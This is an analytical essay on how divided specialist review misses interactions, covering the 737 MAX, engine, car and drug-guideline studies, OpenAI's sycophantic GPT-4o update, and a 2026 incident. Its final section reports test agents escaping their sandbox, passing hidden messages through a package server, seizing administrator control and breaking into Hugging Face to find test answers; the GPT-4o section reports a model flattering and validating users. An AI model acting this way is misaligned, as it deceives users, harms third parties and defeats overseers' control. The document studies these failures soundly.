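A panel covering an unused door had blown out of a MAX in flight the month before, because workers had not replaced the bolts holding it in place. This manufacturing error was unrelated to MCAS, but it led the FAA to limit Boeing's production and increase its inspections. The FAA continued to delegate, however, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority to approve work on its behalf until mid-2028. A 2024 rule requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and tracking hazards across the company. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

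## Studies that counted unexamined interactions in engines, cars and medical guidelines

Three Mile Island, Challenger and the 737 MAX are weak evidence in one respect, because they are famous for ending badly. Perrow's objection about the Babcock and Wilcox memos also applies to neglected interactions, because nobody searches the files of safe projects with the same care. Suppose a hundred engineering projects each leave twenty interactions unexamined, and one project ends in a crash. Anyone who reads only that project's files will find twenty gaps and may conclude that such gaps cause crashes, although the other 99 projects had just as many.

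Disasters can show how a neglected interaction can kill people, but not how often review divided among specialists neglects interactions, or how often the neglected ones do harm. To estimate those rates, someone has to list the interactions in a system, whether or not it failed, and check which ones people dealt with. Researchers have done roughly this for a jet engine, cars and medical guidelines. They studied design work and medical advice rather than safety review, but in each case specialists had divided up something whose parts affect one another.

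### A jet engine and the teams that designed it

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, studied the PW4098, a large airliner engine that Pratt & Whitney developed from an earlier model. The engine had 54 main parts in eight systems, such as the fan, the combustion chamber and the low-pressure turbine. Each part had its own design team, and the company grouped the teams by system, so the organisation chart matched the engine's structure. Six more teams were responsible for making the engine work as a whole.

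The researchers asked experienced engineers which parts depended on which others. One part might have to fit around another, or receive force, material, energy or signals from it. In the low-pressure turbine, for example, vibration can pass from the fixed vanes to the spinning blades. The researchers called each dependence a design interface. They then asked members of each team which other teams they had gone to for technical information during detailed design. They put both sets of answers into grids that listed the parts in the same order, then laid one grid over the other.

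For example, a hair dryer might have four parts, with one group of engineers designing the fan and heater and another designing the switch and casing. Each row of the grid represents a part, and each column represents a part that might affect it.

| | Fan | Heater | Switch | Casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fan** | – | | matched | contact only |
| **Heater** | matched | – | | |
| **Switch** | | | – | matched |
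| **Casing** | | unmatched | matched | – |

The engineers list five interfaces. The heater needs air from the fan, the fan needs current from the switch, the switch and the casing must each fit the other, and the casing must withstand the heater's warmth. Four are matched, because the team whose part is affected consulted the other team. The last, which crosses the boundary between the two groups, is unmatched because the casing team never asked how hot the heater gets. The fan team asked the casing team a question although nobody had listed an interface between their parts. The question may have been unnecessary, or the fan team may have noticed that the casing's grille restricts the air.

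The engine's grid had 54 rows and 2,862 squares to fill. The engineers listed 569 interfaces, of which 220 (39 per cent) were unmatched. The unmatched share was 19 per cent within systems and 52 per cent between them. Sosa and colleagues also rated each interface as strong or weak, based on how many kinds of dependence it involved and how much each kind mattered to the affected part. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in their paper and its supplement.

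| | Interfaces | Unmatched | Share unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, within a system | 96 | 27 | 28% |
| Strong, within a system | 135 | 17 | 13% |
| Weak, between systems | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Strong, between systems | 115 | 53 | 46% |
| **All** | **569** | **220** | **39%** |

Pratt & Whitney had drawn its system boundaries sensibly. Within a system, 70 per cent of the squares held an interface, compared with 13 per cent between systems, as Simon would have predicted. But there were far more squares between systems, so most of the interfaces were there. Of the 250 strong interfaces, 115 crossed a boundary. If parts had been assigned to systems at random, about 220 would have crossed, so the boundaries roughly halved the number. That is a much smaller reduction than the one from 45 to five in the hypothetical system of 100 parts.

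When two parts in different systems had an interface, the team that needed information asked for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent when there was no interface. This explains an odd result in the paper's statistical models, where boundaries between systems seem to strengthen the link between interfaces and contacts. Teams in the same group often talk even when their parts don't interact, but teams in different groups rarely do.

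The teams were much worse at telling which interfaces between systems mattered most. They were clearly more likely to deal with a strong interface than a weak one within a system, but between systems they dealt with 54 per cent of the strong interfaces and 45 per cent of the weak ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In interviews afterwards, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many strong interfaces between systems for weak ones and had not planned for them.

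Six of the engine's eight systems were modular, meaning they connected mainly to a few neighbours. The other two, which included the external pipes and controls, ran through the whole engine. Between two modular systems, 64 per cent of interfaces were unmatched, compared with 46 per cent where one of the spread-out systems was involved. Some teams said they handled the spread-out systems better because those systems affected several aspects of their design at once. Perrow's advice to build from modules therefore has a drawback, since engineers may pay less attention to the few connections that remain between modules.

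### What the unmatched interfaces cost

The unmatched weak interfaces typically made a part perform slightly worse or wear out slightly sooner, but over an engine's life of 25 to 30 years this could add up to significant warranty costs. Two unmatched strong interfaces, each between teams from different modular systems, caused major setbacks. One put excessive loads on the engine in early tests, and the company had to redesign parts and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical part, and nobody discovered this until the first engines were in service, when it cost much more to fix.

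Two major setbacks came from the 53 unmatched strong interfaces between systems, or from 220 if unmatched interfaces of all kinds are counted. The researchers learned about consequences from interviews and did not trace every interface, so they may have missed lesser problems.

Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems by requiring teams to regularly update a document that set out the requirements for each part. In two cases, teams followed the document and saw no need to meet. The document left out loads passing between their parts, which the teams would have found if they had met, and those loads led to problems later.

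The grid records only whether the team whose part was affected asked the other team directly, so 39 per cent is not the share of interfaces that everyone overlooked. Information may have reached the affected team through a third team, and there is evidence that this happened within groups. Some interfaces had not changed since the earlier engine, so the teams may have had nothing to discuss. The six integration teams are a more serious complication, because they were integrating reviewers and dealt with almost everyone. The researchers left them out of the comparison for that reason, but Sosa and colleagues report no significant evidence that design teams passed information through them.

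The count may also be too low, because engineers could list only the interfaces they knew about. In 74 squares, a team had sought information although nobody had listed an interface. Twenty-five of these were between modular systems, and many involved real interfaces that the experts had missed. After the study, the company made specific teams responsible for some of these interactions. One team took on the loads that a broken fan blade sends through the rest of the engine.

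These findings come from one engine at one company, whose organisation chart happened to match its product. *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* notes that research is inconsistent on whether the two usually match. Where they do not, the boundaries between teams may fall in worse places. A new design can also give an existing organisation more to coordinate. *Interplay between product architecture and organizational structure* used a similar grid for another large engineered system and estimated that its new design required 55 new contacts between teams, an increase of a quarter, and 38 new contacts within teams.

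### Warranty repairs at a car maker

The engine study had too few failures for statistical analysis. *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2010) compared a similar mismatch with warranty repairs on a large manufacturer's cars. Repairs take time to accumulate, so the design work was up to five years old when it was studied. By then many engineers had changed jobs, and few could be expected to remember whom they had consulted. According to the trade publication Reliable Plant, the company also refused access to e-mail and telephone records because it considered this too intrusive.

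The researchers used engineering change orders instead. *In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011), a later paper based on the same source, explains that engineers file one of these whenever they release or alter a part. The order records who filed it and why, and which other parts and engineers the change affects. From thousands of these orders, the researchers worked out how closely the car's subsystems, such as the front suspension and the door trim, depended on one another, and how much the engineers responsible for those subsystems dealt with one another. They called the amount by which dependence exceeded contact the coordination deficit.

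Subsystems with a larger deficit needed more warranty repairs. The main analysis covered cars of the 2005 model year, and the researchers repeated it for 2006. In the 2006 cars, the deficit ranged from 0.001 to 0.291, with an average of 0.115 and a standard deviation of 0.068. The model put the increase in warranty incidents at 2.44 per unit of deficit. A whole unit is far more than any subsystem had, so the useful calculation is

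0.068 × 2.44 ≈ 0.17 incidents

for an increase of one standard deviation. The average subsystem had 4.54 incidents, so this is a rise of about 4 per cent, and the margin of error runs from about 1 to 6 per cent. Going from the smallest deficit to the largest would add about 16 per cent.

The association is therefore modest, and its exact size is uncertain for other reasons too. The model controlled for each subsystem's earlier warranty record, which could hide part of the effect if the same poor coordination recurs from year to year. It did not control for the number of connections between a subsystem and the rest of the car. Subsystems with many connections tended to have larger deficits, and connections were also related to repairs independently of the deficit, so the estimate for the deficit may include their effect. In the appendix, adding the deficit to the model raises the share of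 variation explained from 64 to 70 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with so small a coefficient.

Unexpectedly, repairs rose with the number of connections up to a point and then fell, so moderately connected subsystems needed the most repairs. Hopp's explanation, in Reliable Plant, is that everyone expects trouble from the most complex subsystems and gives them plenty of attention, simple ones need little, and those in the middle tend to be overlooked. The 2011 paper supports this in part. Design errors kept rising with the number of connections, but the company also devoted more resources to fixing them, and this extra effort eventually kept the errors from reaching customers.

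Hopp also estimated that poor communication causes about 8 per cent of all quality problems. Managers in the industry had told him that about 40 per cent of their quality problems come from design, and his team traced roughly a fifth of those to inadequate communication. He thought engineers' individual mistakes caused about as many, but more than half of all problems came from manufacturing. The study covers only one company, and change orders record formal dealings, so two engineers who settled a matter over lunch would appear not to have talked. Warranty repairs also reflect cost and inconvenience more than danger.

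### Twelve guidelines, each for one disease

Doctors often treat people who have several diseases, but most guidelines cover one disease at a time. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) compared 12 prescribing guidelines from the United Kingdom's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to see what would happen if a doctor followed more than one.

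A general practitioner and two pharmacists listed the drugs that each of the 12 guidelines recommended for long-term use. They looked up the drugs for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure in the *British National Formulary*, the reference book that most British clinicians use. They counted the pairings between these drugs and any drug on the full list that the book classed as potentially serious. Doctors should avoid such combinations or use them only with caution and monitoring. They also counted conflicts between a drug recommended for one disease and another of the diseases.

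| Guideline | Drugs recommended | Serious drug pairs | Pairs mentioned | Drug–disease conflicts | Conflicts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 133 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Depression | 13 | 89 | One warning about bleeding | 6 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 111 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The warning in the depression guideline concerned the most common type of antidepressant, which raises the risk of bleeding in people who also take aspirin or similar painkillers. Both pairs in the diabetes guideline involved diuretics that make the body retain potassium.

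Chronic kidney disease accounted for 43 of the 48 drug–disease conflicts, so guideline writers could deal with most of them by asking whether each drug is safe for people with poor kidney function. This question matters most for heart failure guidelines, because 23 per cent of people with heart failure also have kidney disease, compared with 4 per cent of people with depression. No single question would cover the conflicts between pairs of drugs, which involve many different drugs and harms. Dumbreck and colleagues thought there were too many of these pairs for any guideline to list.

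The study illustrates the problem with a 72-year-old man who has heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and chronic kidney disease, and has just learned that he also has type 2 diabetes. The usual diabetes drug, metformin, requires caution because of his kidneys. Sulphonylureas, another type of diabetes drug, interact with the warfarin he takes to prevent clots. His heart failure rules out a third option, pioglitazone. Two drugs he already takes, one for blood pressure and one for cholesterol, can damage muscle when combined. Each of these drugs can be a reasonable treatment for one of his conditions, but his doctor has to work out which combinations he can safely take.

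Most of the 333 drug pairs in the table will harm very few people. The formulary classifies pairs by how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. One of the serious pairs for diabetes combines a statin with ciclosporin, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Only 1.4 per cent of people with diabetes have rheumatoid arthritis, and few of those take ciclosporin. Antidepressants and the painkiller tramadol are a more common combination, because more than 27 per cent of people with depression also have a painful condition. Together these drugs can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction. The risk seems to be low, but nobody has measured it well. Clinical trials measure benefits well, but they usually recruit people younger and healthier than the patients most likely to take several drugs.

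The interactions were all known and listed in the formulary, and guideline writers expected doctors to use judgement. The doctor or pharmacist therefore serves as the integrating reviewer for each patient. It is less clear how well this works. Harmful drug reactions and errors cause an estimated 6.5 per cent of unplanned hospital admissions in the UK, and interactions between drugs account for a considerable share of them. But the study by Dumbreck and colleagues did not follow patients, so it cannot show how many of those admissions a better guideline would have prevented. NICE had also published a separate guideline on depression in people with long-term physical illness, which discusses drug interactions at length, but in an appendix that Dumbreck and colleagues say few clinicians will read.

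They proposed that guideline writers estimate how common and severe each interaction is, and include the ones that matter most. They also proposed electronic guidelines that would combine the advice for all of a patient's conditions, though nobody yet knew how best to design these or whether they would work. Computer alerts were already common, and reviews of trials had found that they improve prescribing. But visits to doctors and clinics in the United States because of harmful drug effects had nearly doubled between 1995 and 2005.

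Some official drug warnings rest on little accessible evidence and are too vague to act on. A later paper, *The Development of Practice Recommendations for Drug-Disease Interactions by Literature Review* (2020), describes a six-step method for turning a manufacturer's warning into specific advice. Experts from several disciplines define the disease and the possible harm, choose the drugs to examine, and gather evidence from product information, guidelines, handbooks and research. However, the method covers conflicts between drugs and diseases, which were much less common in the NICE guidelines than conflicts between drugs. It is also a procedure for writing advice and does not measure whether patients do better as a result.

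### How much a gap tells an investigator

Gaps were common in the engine and the medical guidelines, the two cases where researchers counted them directly. Engineers had no direct contact about two-fifths of the engine's interfaces, and guideline writers left out nearly all the serious drug interactions. The evidence that gaps cluster at boundaries comes almost entirely from the engine study, because it was the only one that compared interactions within and between groups. Four-fifths of the interfaces that lacked direct contact were between the engine's systems.

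Most of the gaps also seem to have done no serious harm, though this is the least certain finding. Two unmatched interfaces caused major setbacks at Pratt & Whitney, and the coordination deficit increased car repairs by a few per cent. Dumbreck and colleagues did not measure harm. A gap that usually costs a little money might occasionally kill people, and none of the studies was large enough to detect an accident that happens once in thousands of projects.

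When an investigator finds an unexamined interaction in the files after an accident, similar interactions were probably present in many projects that ended safely. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the cause until the investigator can show how that interaction produced the harm. In the MCAS accidents, investigators could show this using flight recorder data.

Reviewers also can't realistically examine every interaction when there are this many, so the obvious rule is to start with the strongest. Pratt & Whitney's engineers could do this within their own systems but often not between systems, because judging how strongly two parts affect each other takes knowledge of both.

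## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: changes that passed one by one

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the chatbot had started to flatter its users absurdly. The update combined several changes that had each looked good in separate tests. OpenAI also tested the finished combination. Such tests should make interactions easier to find in a chatbot than in a jet engine, because a company can run them before the public relies on the product, without first working out which parts affect each other. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two postmortems, explains how the problem still reached users.

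Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them at the expense of the truth. Researchers already had ways to measure it. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether five assistants gave way to users' opinions or copied their mistakes. After the April update, the chatbot not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, it reassured users who said they had stopped taking their medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

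### What went into the update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes to the model's training separately, combined them into one model, and then evaluated that model for launch.

Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, which are scored on several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The model's eventual behaviour depends on how much weight each signal carries.

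OpenAI named three of the changes in the April update. The first was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It was meant to teach the model from users' reactions, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The second improved the chatbot's memory, which lets it draw on a person's earlier conversations, and the third was fresher training data. The Decoder (2025) reported that, at the release, OpenAI also promised better skills in science and mathematics and a model that steered conversations more actively towards productive results.

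User ratings can reward sycophancy, because people may favor answers that agree with them. The AI newsletter Interconnects argued that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers can show why a small change in the weights might matter, since OpenAI has not published the real ones. Suppose a response's rating is a weighted average of two scores, one from the primary signal and one from user approval. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval carries 30 per cent of the weight, the candid answer rates higher, at 0.75 to 0.69. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer rates higher, at 0.72 to 0.70. Training would then start to push the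 model towards flattery instead of candour, although the weights had moved by only ten percentage points.

### How three harmless changes can add up

Another invented example shows how separate tests can miss a combined effect. A company measures how often its chatbot gives sycophantic answers and sets an alarm at 10 per cent. The current model is at 6 per cent. A new reward signal adds 2 points, a better memory adds 1.5 and fresher data adds 1. Tested alone, the changes give 8, 7.5 and 7 per cent, so all three pass. Even the worst pair reaches only 9.5. All three together give

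6 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 10.5 per cent,

which sets off the alarm.

The changes in this example don't affect one another, so anyone who had the three measurements could have predicted the total by adding them up, but a reviewer who knew only that each change had passed could not. Real changes might also strengthen one another. A model that has learned to seek approval could use what it remembers about a person to please them. If memory doubled the effect of the reward signal, the total would be 12.5 per cent, and nobody could have predicted it from the separate results. In either case, a single sycophancy test on the combined model would have been enough to catch the problem.

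### What each check showed

OpenAI put the combined model through four kinds of check. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details that OpenAI left out. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | What it looked for | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill at mathematics, coding and chat, along with personality and usefulness | Generally good results |
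| Expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's guidelines | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use | Users liked the model |

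None of these measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly concerned people who want help with something harmful, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block a launch. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

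The user trial was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with everyone else's. According to four employees, people preferred the version that became the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But one of the trial's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result therefore could not show whether the model had become more useful or better at pleasing people.

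The expert testers were the only people who noticed anything wrong, and accounts differ on how much they noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never turned its discussion into a formal finding.

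OpenAI had to decide whether testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model that had done well in automated evaluations and a user trial. It launched the model and later said this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' concerns. Boisjoly was in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch, when he could not quantify his concern about the seals. The testers' concern was easier to quantify because tests for sycophancy already existed.

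### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

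The earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI's trial compared HH with that version, it could show only how much worse HH was, not how sycophantic ChatGPT had already become.

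The harm from the update is hard to separate from that of the versions before and after it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases extend well beyond the few days when the update was in use, so they are evidence about sycophantic chatbots in general rather than this particular combination of changes.

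### Interaction or missing test

Of the three questions to ask about an accident, the one about interaction is the hardest to answer here. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, but neither postmortem reports results from removing one change at a time. The first postmortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. If so, one badly weighted signal caused most of the harm. Its effect would still have depended on the other signals, since it did harm by outweighing them.

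Later research makes it plausible that other changes contributed. *Pander Score* (2026) cites the 2025 paper *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, which is relevant to memory. It also cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper. According to that paper's title, training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy, so a team that improves a chatbot's tone can make its answers less truthful. But neither paper can show how much each change mattered in HH.

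There is stronger evidence that the review itself was inadequate. The individual checks may have been sound for what they measured, but together they did not cover sycophancy, a known failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should definitely have had such tests. Designing one did not require knowing which change was to blame or how the changes affected one another. The missing test would have been a gap in coverage even if the update had contained only one change.

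The people who approved the launch were responsible for the combined model. They had the results of all the checks, which made them the integrating reviewers. If the employees' account of the Slack channel is right, the Model Behavior team saw the danger but could not get others to act. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers sensed that the model had changed but did not identify how, and the people approving the launch did not ask them to investigate further.

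Specialists did differ over what heavy use meant. The product team treated frequent return visits as a sign of success. But OpenAI's safety researchers, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use the chatbot more, but the correlation was still a reason to doubt that more daily use was good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the company did nothing with the suggestion for months. The findings had been online since March, so the product team could have read them before it chose HH.

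### Changes to launch checks

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those with hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In its first postmortem, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures addressed the lack of a sycophancy test and the decision to overrule testers. They did not change how OpenAI combined separate adjustments, which fits the view that the combination was not the main fault.

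GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the slower one that reasons before answering. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses from the faster model were 69 per cent less common than from GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on such a score, so these results need outside confirmation. User ratings were weak evidence in April for the same reason, since the GPT-4o update had been trained on them.

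Commercial pressure continued. Some paying users wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for them, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models still show sycophancy. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest money, and indicated which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, because a model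 can stop flattering users and still favour their side of a question.

The same study also tested how sycophantic advice affects people. About 1,500 participants made decisions with or without a chatbot. In the average conversation, 62 per cent of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning. Even so, participants who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they used the chatbot than if they had none. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed its bias. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this effect largely vanished, and participants rated the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

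That last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's trial, in which users preferred HH, but the two measured different things. The participants made set decisions, many of which had a right answer, while ChatGPT's users could talk about anything and choose whether to come back. People may want accurate advice about an investment and reassurance about a relationship. In May 2026 Willison quoted an Anthropic study of personal guidance that found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations with its model Claude overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A launch test that reported only the average would miss most of this variation.

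OpenAI's checks gave conflicting results again in August 2026, when it updated ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but has no separate section on sycophancy. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous model to 90.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users. A trial with real users found no increase in bad responses. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the difference. The tests were deliberately difficult, and the new score was still above the 85.2 per cent of a model released in May, so the decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. But OpenAI had promised to block launches over worrying measurements even when user trials looked good, and it launched this model before it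 could explain why the results differed.

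## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: what each team saw

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did harm while the company was still testing them, rather than after release as the GPT-4o update had. During an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks.

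OpenAI described these occasions in a technical report on 26 August and in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, released a 91-page analysis at the same time, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, the week of the breach. All three occasions came before that week, so the account of who knew what comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation. The company had an interest in making its staff's decisions look good, but several of the facts it disclosed count against it, and those are easier to believe.

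### Who noticed what

Much of the trouble involved Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted so that agents without internet access could install software packages. OpenAI meant most agents to work separately. On 12 May, one of them left a note in Artifactory asking the others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. By late May, agents had also found ways to reach the internet from runs that were supposed to be offline.

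| Date | Who noticed | Signal | How they understood it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The wider implications were not yet understood | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | On-call responders | A security alert about suspicious network activity | A cybersecurity test was causing it, and its agents were using Artifactory as a message board | They advised that the run need not stop |
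| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Artifactory had crashed, and an intruder had administrator control of it | A compromise of infrastructure | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI's own data might be affected | OpenAI asked Hugging Face about its data |
| 19 July | Incident responders | An alert about unusual use of accounts linked to Artifactory | Unexpected behaviour in a test, with no known link to Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests that evening |
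| 20 July | Incident responders and Hugging Face | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies were probably investigating the same event | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

On 17 July, four days after the breach ended, OpenAI still thought it might be a victim. Hugging Face had blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder, but had not named OpenAI. When OpenAI's responders got in touch again on 20 July, Hugging Face told them that it had already replaced two of the credentials they had found. It added that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation, so each company had evidence that helped make sense of the other's.

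According to an early Reuters timeline, relayed by The Decoder, the agents began trying to escape on 9 July, at least a week before OpenAI connected the events. Reuters also mentioned earlier red flags. OpenAI's report dated the first one its staff saw to late May, which makes the delay almost eight weeks.

### The decisions of 27 June and 5 July

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. The on-call staff had found the right cause and knew that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network, but they still advised that the test could go on. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working.

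The staff also missed a problem within their own field. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, but responders found the evidence of this only on 5 July. By then the agents had used that control for more than a week, and their activity had brought the service down. Detecting an intruder with administrator rights is ordinary security work that doesn't require any theory of how AI agents behave.

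Perrow's warning about hindsight applies here too, because on-call staff at a large company handle many alerts. But the responders had investigated this one and learned that the agents were doing two things OpenAI had not meant them to do.

The response on 5 July was much faster. Within about a day the responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used to gain control, and started a rebuilt version. They also told the service's developer about the flaw. The rebuild unintentionally erased the message board. OpenAI later wrote that the board's existence and "the significance of the inter-agent communication activity were not apparent" to those in charge of the response.

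The repair worked for about two days. On 6 July, within twelve hours of the rebuilt service coming online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight (UTC, as in OpenAI's report), agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

The repair failed partly because of another flaw and partly because the model itself had changed. The research model behind most of the breach had been in training while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during training. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so erasing the board did not remove the agents' tendency to leave messages.

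The incident came from an interaction between flaws in Artifactory and the agents' behavior, which different specialists understand. Agents that kept to their assigned task would probably have left the flaws alone, and a tendency to leave notes would have done little damage in a properly sealed environment. Security engineers could inspect and repair the service, but someone had to understand what the model had learned in training to know that it would look for a new way to do the same thing.

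### Knowledge divided among teams

One explanation for the missed warnings is that OpenAI's researchers and its security staff each knew part of what was happening. OpenAI's own account supports this. The company wrote that novel behaviour by agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising it can take people from alignment (the study of how to make models pursue what their developers intend), safety, security and the later stages of training. A team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not recognise their importance. This fits well with Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy.

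The evidence for a split between research and security is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI described the people who noticed the problem in May only as "an internal team", so they may not have been researchers. The responders on 27 June were handling a security alert, and they knew about the message board eight days before the incident response leaders failed to take it into account. At least part of the gap therefore seems to have been within the same function, either between on-call staff and their leaders or between one incident and the next.

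"Not apparent" is also ambiguous. Perhaps nobody told the leaders about the message board, or perhaps they received a report and did not see why it mattered. A better reporting route would help in the first case. In the second, more reports might only have added to what the leaders overlooked, and they would have needed someone working with them who understood how agents behave.

### Tests without monitors

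OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. They covered many of its most important training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but OpenAI said the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

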